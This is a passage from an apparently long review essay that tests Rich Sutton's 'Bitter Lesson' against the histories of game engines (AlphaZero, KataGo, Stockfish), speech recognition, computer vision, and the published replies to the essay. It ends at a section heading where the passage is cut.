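AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It begins with random play. For each position its network outputs a probability for every move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Tree search then uses these outputs to find better move probabilities, **π**, and the game eventually ends with a real result, *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training reduces the quantity

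(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the second makes its first impressions more like the results of a search. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces better games to learn from.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports AlphaZero's results. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, for a score of 57%, or a lead of about 50 rating points. It examined 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, though each of its evaluations took much more calculation. In Go, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero.

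AlphaZero trained for only 9 hours in chess, but it generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, equivalent to about five years of work for a single chip. Training for Go took 13 days on the same number of chips.

Nielsen guessed, without claiming evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. A rough calculation supports him. Each of the 5,000 chips could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, so together they could perform about 1.5 × 10²² in nine hours. Hsu estimated that Deep Blue sustained the equivalent of 8 trillion instructions a second, at which rate it would have needed 59 years to match that total. The operations are not equivalent, and the chips would not have run at full speed, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, Deep Blue would have needed about six years. The neural-network chess programs of the period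 were also weak. NeuroChess, from 1995, had 175 handmade input features and still won only 13% of its games against the free program GnuChess.

AlphaZero's designers described it as having no domain knowledge except the rules. Their 2017 preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gives a longer list:

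- The program has a perfect copy of the rules, which it uses to work out the result of every move during search.
- Its inputs and outputs match the grid of the board, and they encode how pieces move and special rules such as castling.
- The typical number of legal moves determines how much randomness it adds to encourage exploration.
- Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length, based on typical games, count as draws.

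AlphaZero also has a convolutional network, whose built-in assumptions suit Go particularly well. They suit chess less well, because pawns move differently from their starting squares and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero used the same architecture for chess and still beat Stockfish.

The evidence on symmetry is more favourable to Sutton. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the value of the position, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess lacks the symmetry, but it still won most of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. When Silver and colleagues replaced the grid-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same. In both cases the built-in structure seems to have reduced the training needed without raising the program's final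 strength.

### KataGo and the price of generality

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) addresses how much training such knowledge saves. Wu's program, KataGo, starts from random play and uses no human games, but it includes some Go-specific help. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 processor-years, roughly fifty times as much. If the computation a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, a fiftyfold saving is equivalent to about eleven years of that growth.

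To find out how much each group of improvements helped, Wu removed one group at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Training time without it | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching most moves quickly and a few thoroughly | 1.37 times as long | No |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then cleaning up the training data | 1.25 times | No |
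| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times | No |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times | No |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 times | Yes |
| Go features and shortcuts at the end of the game | 1.55 times | Yes |

Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of about 3.6 from the general improvements and 2.6 from the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 together. The remaining factor of about five is unexplained. Wu suspected that longer test runs would have shown larger gains, and that some of the difference came from infrastructure and implementation. The general improvements mattered more, but knowledge of Go still more than halved the training time.

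The line between general and specific is also less clear than the table suggests. Training the network to predict who will own each point gives it feedback about which part of the board it misjudged, which a win or loss alone does not provide. Wu thought the same idea would help whenever a result is the sum of smaller events. Applying it here required an understanding of Go scoring, but the principle is general. Other savings may not transfer as easily. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a 2026 paper that takes KataGo as its closest model, warns that the usefulness of these techniques depends on the game.

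KataGo is also a test of whether built-in knowledge leads to a plateau. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks had trained for more than 15,000 processor-days, about thirty times as long as the original run. They had become stronger while still using handmade features as inputs, and KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. Nobody trained a version without the features for as long, so they may have made KataGo weaker than it could have been, but they clearly did not stop it from improving with more computation.

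Sutton is right about the outcome in Go and the roughly twenty-year delay after chess, but wrong that all the efforts to use human knowledge or the game's special features proved "irrelevant, or worse". AlphaGo needed human games for its first victories, and Wu's KataGo paper, which appeared a few weeks before Sutton's essay, found that AlphaZero was "far from obsoleting" game-specific inputs. Go therefore supports Sutton's historical claim, but KataGo weakens his causal claim and his advice. Better methods, some based on knowledge of the game, achieved in about two years what would have taken much longer with cheaper hardware alone.

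### Stockfish replaces its evaluation function

Sutton chose his cases in hindsight, but chess provided a new one after his essay. In 2019 Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop, still scored positions with a formula built from handmade features such as pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, introduced NNUE, a small neural network that scores positions and is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The idea came from shogi. The developers kept the old formula but stopped changing it, because they hoped it might still be a source of ideas for the network or the search.

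Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation formula in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation, which describes the formula as probably the best of its kind. The formula made up about a quarter of the program's code, yet in three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by only about 2 points. A Lichess page that quotes the project's wiki, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the neural one.

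Sutton's prediction was accurate for evaluation. Within a few years, a learned function surpassed what experts had built over decades, and the expert work then added almost nothing. One of the developers' reasons was that they no longer wanted to maintain the code, which is a mild version of Sutton's claim that old knowledge gets in the way.

But Stockfish remains a specialised chess engine. It still uses alpha-beta search, which its developers keep refining for chess. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, its network is trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish therefore combines the results of general self-play learning with chess-specific engineering, and that combination consistently wins the main computer championships.

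Human-designed inputs have also returned. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, added features that encode which pieces attack which others. The developers spent more than half a year on them, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records a gain of about 14 points in one test. Stockfish 19 then added features for pairs of pawns. These inputs are simpler than the old formula, in which people also decided how much each feature was worth. The network now learns those values, but people still choose the features, which Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery would rule out.

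## The historical record in speech recognition and computer vision

Progress in speech and vision is harder to judge than in board games, because researchers moved to harder tasks as their programs improved and no single rating covers all the decades. Sutton takes his speech example from a 1970s competition in which, by his account, statistical systems beat knowledge-based ones and "did much more computation". In fact, the winner mixed both approaches and used little computation. Statistical systems clearly won about ten years later.

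### The speech competition of 1971 to 1976

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the Speech Understanding Research programme from 1971 to 1976. Ordinary speech is hard to transcribe partly because speakers leave no gaps between words. A program that cannot clearly identify two of the sounds in a phrase may have to choose among four readings, including "till Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings".

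*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reproduces the target a study group set in 1971. Within five years, a program should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using 1,000 words and a highly artificial grammar. It should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time and need no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A misrecognized word did not count as an error if the program still produced the right database query.

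The study group wanted programs to use many kinds of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate components for syllables, words, grammar and so on. Each component posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where the others could build on them. HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, linked similar components in a fixed arrangement. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, merged most of its knowledge into one network in advance. The System Development Corporation (SDC) entered a fourth system.

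| System | Errors in meaning | Million instructions per second of speech | Average number of possible next words | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers |
| Hearsay-II | 9% and 26% | 85 | 33 and 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker |

HWIM and the SDC system had to choose among far more possible words, so their error rates are weak evidence about whether their methods were worse. Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable because they worked on the same task. Harpy was the only system that clearly met the target. It also did the least computation of the four, about a tenth of what the target allowed, whereas Sutton says the winning side did more computation.

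### How a hidden Markov model works

The statistical method Sutton names is the *hidden Markov model*. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed the theory in the late 1960s. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994), in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, explain how it recognises speech:

1. The program measures the sound every hundredth of a second and replaces each measurement with the closest of, say, 256 stored sound patterns.
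2. Each phoneme has its own model with a few states, usually three, which roughly correspond to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state gives every pattern a probability.
3. At each step the model either stays in its current state or moves forward, and each option has its own probability. Staying longer accounts for slow speech.
4. The program multiplies the probabilities along each route through the states and chooses the most probable route.

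The states are "hidden" because different routes can produce the same patterns. Take a made-up model with two states and two patterns, A and B. State 1 produces A with probability 0.8, and state 2 produces A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The model stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, moves on with probability 0.4, and stays in state 2 with probability 0.5. For the sequence A, A, B, two routes start in state 1 and end in state 2:

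route 1, 1, 2: 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.11

route 1, 2, 2: 0.8 × (0.4 × 0.3) × (0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.03

The first route is therefore the better explanation. The number of routes grows exponentially with the length of the recording, but the next step depends only on the current state, so the Viterbi algorithm can find the best route without trying them all.

A second algorithm estimates the probabilities from recordings. It needs a transcript and a pronunciation dictionary, but nobody has to mark where each sound begins and ends. Makhoul and Schwartz considered this one of the method's most important properties, because training takes a lot of computing but little human labour. Sutton also recommends using computing in place of human labour.

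### Harpy's mixed ancestry

James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, used a hidden Markov model in a system called Dragon, which he first demonstrated in 1974. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy compares it with Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II. Across a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I got 69% wrong, but Dragon was 5 to 10 times slower because it searched every path through its network. This comparison best fits Sutton's account, since a general statistical model used more computation and beat a program built on separate modules of expertise. However, Hearsay-I got only 21% of sentences wrong on spoken chess moves, which its builders had carefully trained it to recognize.

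Harpy came out of an attempt to find out which design choices in those two systems mattered (Lowerre, 1976, *The Harpy speech recognition system*). Like Dragon, it used a single network in which every path was an allowed pronunciation of an allowed sentence. But Lowerre left out Dragon's probabilities for moving between states and replaced its exhaustive search with *beam search*, which drops any path whose score falls too far behind the best one. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the network against the recording.

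Much of that network's content was linguistic knowledge. People wrote the grammar and the rules for how sounds change where two words meet, while Lowerre used partly automatic methods to learn pronunciations and sound templates from recordings. A program then took 13 hours to compile this into the 15,000-node network.

Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing Hearsay-II, thought Harpy was more accurate for three main reasons. It was efficient enough to keep unpromising search paths for longer, it had better rules for the boundaries between words, and its builders had tested and tuned it more. Search therefore helped, as Sutton would expect, but so did hand-written phonetic rules. Reddy called the programme one of the few examples in AI where additional knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. That goes against Sutton's claim that human knowledge tends to make a method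 less able to use computation.

Sutton may have followed a later version of this history. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, remembered Dragon as clearly the best system in the programme and Harpy as the best system without hidden Markov models. But Dragon is not among the four systems in the final comparison, and Reddy described Harpy as the most successful connected-speech system up to then. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, instead count Harpy as a hidden Markov system. If they are right, Sutton was right about the winner, but he still left out Harpy's hand-written rules and overstated how much computation it used.

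### When statistical methods won

IBM sent people to the programme's meetings but did not compete. According to Jelinek, who led its speech group, the company had started speech research because it feared that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Speech recognition seemed likely to need a lot of computing power.

For a recorded sound *A*, the IBM group looked for the word sequence *W* with the highest value of

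P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. IBM estimated it by counting how often each word followed each pair of words in a large body of text. One of the group's linguists had promised to write a small grammar for this purpose but never did.

In *Up from trigrams!*, Jelinek (1991) dates the first experimental results with a "large" vocabulary to 1976. The sentences came from patents and contained only the 1,000 most frequent words. By 1984, IBM's Tangora system could transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary in close to real time, but speakers had to pause between words, and the system needed separate training for each speaker.

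Makhoul and Schwartz write, citing a 1986 paper, that researchers showed that hidden Markov models were superior soon after DARPA began a new programme in 1984. Until then only a handful of organisations had used the models. Error rates in the programme later fell to a fifth of their previous level within five years. Makhoul and Schwartz credit shared collections of recordings, better models of sound and word order, and a faster cycle of experiments. Better search methods and faster workstations let a researcher run a large experiment overnight and change the design the next morning. Faster computers therefore helped researchers find better methods as well as run them, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of computation from the effect of better methods when testing Sutton's causal claim.

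Linguistic knowledge also continued to help. Speakers pronounce a phoneme differently depending on the sounds around it, and training a separate model for each context roughly halved the error rate.

Statistical speech recognition met resistance of the kind Sutton describes. Huang, Baker and Reddy recall that linguists and AI experts doubted that anything as simple as a Markov model could represent language. The linguists were right that no natural language has that structure, but a model can be a useful approximation without being a correct theory of language. IBM's statisticians were themselves "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat their word counts, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of English sentences with the grammatical structure marked, so that a program could learn it.

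### What survived into end-to-end systems

Until about 2010, leading speech recognition systems described each slice of sound with *mel-frequency cepstral coefficients*. Engineers had designed these measurements around the mel scale, which imitates how human hearing spaces out frequencies. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft then introduced deep neural networks to score the sounds, and by 2012 several large laboratories had reported big improvements. The networks still predicted the states of hidden Markov models, so most of the older design remained.

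Systems that convert sound to text with a single network appeared around 2014, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. It uses no phonemes or pronunciation dictionary, but its input still represents audio frequencies on the mel scale.

| Hand-designed part | What replaced it | When the change began |
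|---|---|---|
| Grammar written for one task | Word statistics | About 1978, at IBM |
| Cepstral coefficients | Simpler spectrograms and learned features | After 2010 |
| Phonemes and pronunciation dictionaries | Networks that output text directly | About 2014 |
| Mel scale | Learned filters in some systems | Still in Whisper in 2022 |

Over the long run, speech recognition moved in the direction Sutton describes. In 1994, Makhoul and Schwartz expected further progress to depend on better ways to build knowledge of speech into mathematical models, but researchers went on to remove most of that knowledge. Pronunciation dictionaries, however, remained part of leading systems for nearly forty years after the DARPA competition. Those systems improved enormously over that time as they gained data and computing power, so any plateau the dictionaries caused came very late.

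### Edges, cylinders and SIFT

In vision, Sutton lists three kinds of hand-built knowledge. An *edge* is a place where brightness changes sharply, often at the boundary of an object. Early programs joined edges into outlines and compared these with stored shapes. A *generalized cylinder* is the solid made by moving a cross-section along an axis while letting its size change. A few of them can represent an arm or an aircraft. Rodney Brooks, who later replied to Sutton's essay, used them around 1980 in a program for finding aeroplanes in aerial photographs.

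David Lowe introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999 as a method for describing small patches of an image. It finds distinctive points at several levels of blur, which lets it recognise the same point at different sizes. It then rotates the patch around each point to a standard direction, divides it into 16 cells and measures how strongly brightness changes in eight directions within each cell. The resulting 128 numbers stay almost the same when the image is rotated or enlarged, or when the lighting changes moderately.

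In object recognition, people usually combined SIFT with learning, although Sutton treats the two as opposites. By the mid-2000s, a typical program extracted SIFT descriptions from an image, grouped similar ones into "visual words" and counted how often each word occurred. A statistical classifier then learned from labelled examples which counts indicated a bicycle or a face. The program thus learned to interpret measurements that people had chosen, much as Stockfish's current evaluation function does.

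### The 2012 ImageNet result

The ImageNet challenge was an annual competition in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the result counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Online workers had checked the photographs by hand.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) gives its error rate as 15.3%, more than 10 percentage points better than earlier systems. The runner-up, at 26.2%, combined classifiers trained on hand-designed features. The Toronto team trained AlexNet in five to six days on two graphics cards made for video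 games.

Human labels don't explain most of the gap, because the other entrants had the same 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave two of the seven networks in their final entry extra labelled images, but averaging the predictions of the other five still gave an error rate of 16.4%. Labels did, however, make a network of this size practical. Most earlier collections contained only tens of thousands of images, few enough for such a network to memorise. Even with ImageNet, the team had to multiply the data by cropping and mirroring the photographs, which relies on human knowledge that, for example, mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label.

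Computation was also essential. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since 1989, so the basic design was over twenty years old. If the computation available for a fixed budget doubles every two years, the same money would have bought 1/128 as much in 1998, and AlexNet's training would have taken about two years. Researchers might have managed one run, but not the many needed to find a good design. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. This is close to Sutton's thesis, except that it gives data as much weight as computation.

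The contest did not measure how much convolution contributed, because the team did not enter a comparable network without it. The team argued that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so the network needed a lot of prior knowledge, which they used convolution to provide. Brooks later made this point against Sutton, and researchers have since tested it with vision transformers, which use little convolution.

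AlexNet is good evidence that learned features can beat designed ones when labels and computation are plentiful. It is weaker evidence that computation beat human knowledge, because the winning network used both. Sutton's remark that vision researchers have "discarded" edges needs qualifying. They stopped designing edge detectors by hand, but many of the filters in AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges.

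### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure the field's acceptance of the lesson directly. They took a random sample of 200 papers a year from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), from 2005 to 2024. Three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- learning over hand-engineering
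- search over rules of thumb
- ability to improve with more computation
- generality over specificity
- fundamental principles over imitation of human or biological intelligence.

Scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, but the search score did not rise similarly. The models' scores agreed fairly well on every scale except the last, but no human experts checked them.

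Yousefi and Collins compared each paper's total score with its citations, separately for each year. In 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. They conclude that agreement with the lesson became more predictive of citations over time, but their figures show a peak followed by a decline. The total score explained at most 5% of the variation in citations in any year before 2015, 13% to 17% from 2015 to 2017, and 0.2% to 9% from 2018 on.

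The scales are also less precise than they look. The models' instructions classed gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, as a form of search. The instructions also gave deep learning as an example of a general method, so an abstract could score well just by describing a neural network, even one with many built-in assumptions about images.

Citations measure what other researchers read and build on. When most of a field moves to deep learning, papers on it have more potential readers, whether or not each method works better than its rivals. To test which methods work, Yousefi and Collins would have needed to compare accuracy on shared benchmarks, and the computation and built-in knowledge behind each result.

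The study is more useful as evidence about Sutton's psychological claim that researchers cling to their own expertise. Vision researchers' abstracts changed within a few years of AlexNet, so if they clung to theirs, they did not do so for long. Some now also apply the lesson to their choice of problems. Brown IVL (2026), a vision group at Brown University, wrote that many tasks it had thought fundamental no longer seemed so, and called this an opportunity to re-examine the field's assumptions.

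### Choosing the cases afterwards

Sutton knew how all four of his stories had turned out when he chose them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has 40 fields and general methods have overtaken knowledge-based ones in only ten. Someone who picked four fields at random would have about a 1 in 435 chance of finding four victories for general methods, while someone looking for good illustrations would find four every time. Four successes out of four would therefore be strong evidence if the sample were random, but almost no evidence about the other 36 fields if the author picked them because they fit.

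Sutton's examples probably fall somewhere between a fair sample and a hand-picked one. Chess, speech and vision were famous problems decades before anyone knew which methods would win, so he did not search obscure fields for favourable examples. But fame also depends partly on success, and there is no celebrated victory to remember in a field where experts still write the rules, or where a general method used a lot of computation and failed.

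Three of Sutton's four cases rely on the same advance, deep neural networks, so counting them separately exaggerates how often the pattern has recurred. Speech recognition and computer vision adopted deep networks within a few years of each other, with some of the same Toronto researchers involved. AlphaGo then used convolutional networks, which had already worked well on images.

Hindsight can affect how methods are classified as well as which fields are chosen as examples. Harpy and Deep Blue both combined extensive search with much human knowledge, and once they had won, they were easy to describe as victories for computation. A fairer historical test would take a list of problems from an old funding programme or conference and define "general" and "knowledge-based" before looking at the results. It would then record whether and when general methods took the lead on each problem.

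## The replies that said human knowledge had moved

Within ten days of Sutton's essay, at least three people had published replies, and others followed over the next year. Most accepted that programs with less hand-written knowledge had won. They argued that the winners still depended on human knowledge in places Sutton had not counted, or that he had drawn the wrong conclusion from the contests he chose.

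### Brooks and the total cost

The most detailed early reply was *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), published on 19 March 2019, six days after the essay. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argued that learning systems had moved the human work instead of eliminating it.

His first example was convolution, which people designed so that a network can recognise an object anywhere in the frame. He thought a network that had to learn this too would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

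His second was colour constancy, the human ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. The light reaching the eye from a stop sign changes between noon and dusk, but people still see red. Image networks had no built-in equivalent, and Brooks blamed this for a well-known error in which a network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that if researchers collected more photographs to fix the problem, people would have to put the knowledge into the photographs and their labels, which is "just as much building knowledge in" as programming a colour-constancy stage.

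He said the same of network architectures, training procedures and specialised chips, all of which people have to design. His "better lesson" was that researchers should compare everything each solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. A method that reduces one kind of human effort may require more of another.

*From Machine Learning to Robotics* (2021) supports his point about data. It describes the way people select and present data to a learning agent as an implicit inductive bias, and says no principled theory yet explains how to make those choices.

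The colour-constancy example has held up less well. Researchers had calculated where to put the tape on the stop sign to fool that particular network, so the error is weak evidence about ordinary changes of light. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) also gave a different account of why image labelling had succeeded, one that Sutton could have used as an example. It said that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical, which meant getting rid of line finding, shape, shading and colour constancy.

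### Does the argument refute the essay?

Brooks took Sutton to be saying that "we should just use more computation and that always wins". Brooks's examples refute this hard reading. But Sutton also wrote that someone had to find a way to use the computation, and he explicitly accepted convolution. Every winner in his essay is a program that people wrote. In a later podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. When an interviewer suggested that he meant scaling with computation rather than with data, he replaced "data" with "human input".

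That correction helps to sort Brooks's examples. Somebody designs convolution once, and the same few lines of code then work for any number of images. Labels are different, because each new task needs its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand-built system takes 10 person-years for each task. A general method takes 100 person-years to develop and then 2 person-years per task to prepare the data. For *n* tasks, the general method needs less human work when

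100 + 2*n* < 10*n*, or *n* > 12.5

The reusable design therefore saves work overall from the thirteenth task onward. If preparing the data takes 8 person-years per task, the design saves work only after fifty tasks, and at 10 person-years it never does. Moving human work into a reusable design is compatible with Sutton's argument, but the benefit can disappear if people must prepare new data for every task. The example also leaves out the cost of computation, which Brooks would include.

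Sutton's own side now also argues that human knowledge has moved. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, told Sequoia Capital that synthetic data, training examples generated by a program, still depends on people to decide which examples are good. He asked who would produce it if all the engineers at the big AI companies went on vacation, and how many engineers it had taken to build the simulators in which self-driving cars train. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach language models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Javed sees this kind of work as a reason to apply Sutton's lesson more strictly and let agents learn from their own experience, whereas Brooks saw it as a reason to doubt the lesson.

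The relocation argument therefore doesn't refute the soft reading. It is a stronger objection to Sutton's advice to build in only "meta-methods", because convolution contains a fact about images as well as a method for discovering such facts. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that his essay says so at the start. The essay does say that knowledge and computation need not conflict. But his recent position is milder than the essay's closing warning that building in what people already know makes it harder to understand how discovery works.

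In his 2025 article, Brooks extended the argument to the way engineers prepare data before learning begins. Speech systems divide sound into short frames and frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineering that kept compressed speech intelligible to people. Image systems arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid. Language models split text into pieces of words, drawn from a set of about 50,000 for English. The language example is the weakest, because people decide only that the text should be split, and a program then picks the pieces by counting how often they occur.

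Brooks also used the argument to predict that some companies' attempts to train humanoid robots on video of people using their hands will fail, because video leaves out touch. In one experiment he describes, a woman with numbed fingertips took four times as long as usual to light a match. No one has developed a way to record and replay touch as we can with sound, and Brooks thinks profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. This forecast is a riskier test of his view than explaining past successes. However, the lack of touch data is a shortage of data, which is consistent with Sutton's argument. The failure of video-trained robots would count against Sutton only if robots with touch sensors still needed people to design how they process touch data.

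### The knowledge that survived

Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, replied in a Twitter thread that the history of AI was a success story about incorporating human knowledge, according to *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, a spring 2019 issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed. He said researchers had followed an ordinary strategy: "try many things and discard the 99% that fail." He considered the remaining 1% as crucial to modern AI as massive computation. His examples were convolution and the recurrence in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time while carrying a memory forward. If he is right, researchers should ask what human knowledge to build in, when and how.

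A defender of Sutton can accept that 1% of attempts to build in human knowledge succeed and still argue that a researcher who makes one will probably waste the effort. But most new general methods fail too. Choosing between the two strategies requires knowing both failure rates, and Whiteson's percentages are a figure of speech.

His examples are now much weaker. The *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, has replaced LSTMs in language processing, and many vision networks now use little or no convolution. In *The Bittersweet Lesson*, Hill (2024) explains why the transformer's success is strange. Related words are close together in most sentences. Across languages, the most common distance between them is one word, and the median is one or two. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs favour short connections, so they have the right bias for language. Transformers consistently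 do better, even though they have no built-in preference for short distances. They use *self-attention*, which lets a word draw on other words in the passage however far away they are.

Hill argues that building common patterns into a model gains little, because the model easily learns them from their frequency. The built-in bias then hinders the model on rare cases, such as a sentence in which seven repetitions of "very" separate "banana" from "yellow". He concludes that a model can discover any useful bias that an expert can discover in the data, and that designers should instead add biases that improve scale, learning or search.

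Self-attention is such a bias, because a computer can carry out its comparisons in parallel. People designed it, so Whiteson's general claim still holds without his examples. Hill also describes self-attention as a search over possible meanings, such as the two senses of "flies" in "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". This is a loose use of "search", since the network weighs the possibilities in one pass rather than generating candidates and evaluating each one. Even so, Hill offers a rule for telling good assumptions from bad ones, which Sutton's essay lacks.

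The rule works less well in physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, which physicists use to calculate how particles behave on a grid of points. Deep learning works on these problems once designers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

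Hill and Rezende appear to disagree, since a symmetry that a physicist can write down is the kind of thing Hill would leave to the model. They could both be right if, as a reader commented under Brooks's post, the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions but not correct ones. A preference for nearby words sometimes rules out a correct answer, but an exact physical symmetry never does. In his reply, also from spring 2019, Max Welling uses learning theory to consider when to build in assumptions.

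People also seem to start with assumptions. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) says that cognitive scientists would find it "rather extreme" to describe the mind as general-purpose networks with few initial constraints. It emphasises early concepts of number, space, agency and objects, which help people learn from little data. Sutton's list of things designers should not build in also includes space, objects and multiple agents. Brooks similarly complained that a network might need billions of examples where a person needs a handful.

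A defender of Sutton can answer that evolution, not a designer, produced the human biases by trying variations and keeping what worked, which resembles search. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so the human example doesn't show that leaving everything to search is practical.

### Learning how to learn

Andy Kitchen's *A Meta Lesson*, another reply from March 2019, combined the two positions. Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019) summarises it as the view that systems that learn better ways of learning (*meta-learning*) require both human ingenuity and massive computation.

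Sutton could accept most of that, since he recommends "meta-methods", and people have to invent the first ones. The combined view is also hard to disprove, because nearly every AI system uses both ingredients. It is easier to test whether the human share shrinks over time.

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which appeared two months after Sutton's essay, argued that learned solutions would keep replacing hand-designed ones, as they had in the past. It proposed extending this trend to network architectures, learning algorithms and the environments in which agents train. Little work had begun on environments at the time, and judging by the companies Patel describes, people still build many of them by hand.

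Oh and colleagues developed a method for discovering reinforcement learning algorithms. Lehman (2025) describes it as an advance in meta-learning, a field that could in theory take over much of machine learning research.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) has the best data on architectures. An AI system proposed 1,773 architectures, and 105 were included in a gallery of the most successful. A language model then classified the ideas in each design by source.

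| Source of the design ideas | All 1,773 architectures | The 105 in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Human research literature | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| New ideas | about 10% | 6.6% |

About half the ideas came from papers written by people, although people did not design the individual networks. Brooks could say that human knowledge had moved again. But the system's own experiments contributed more to the successful designs than to the rest, as Sutton would hope. The researchers also compared a run using literature chosen by people with one using literature chosen by an AI. After 120 results, the best scores were 2.52 and 2.55 respectively, so the AI's selection did about as well, at least in this pair of runs.

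Brooks wrote in 2019 that most machine learning problems need a human to design a suitable network and training procedure. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests one part of the judgement this takes, predicting how training will turn out. Leading AI models did this substantially better than human experts. The models were better at predicting the effect of changing the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, than that of changing the architecture. The benchmark uses synthetic data and short training runs, so it can't show how well the models would choose experiments for a large training run. But Brooks can no longer assume that this judgement has to come from a person.

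On his blog, Peike Li describes the whole process as human knowledge that "keeps moving upstream" while machines take over the layers below. Li names evaluation and alignment as the next layers, and says that scale cannot yet reach architecture design, though the architecture experiment suggests that it has started to. This version of the relocation argument fits Sutton's history, because with each move machines take over a job that people used to do.

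### Bailey and the wrong measure

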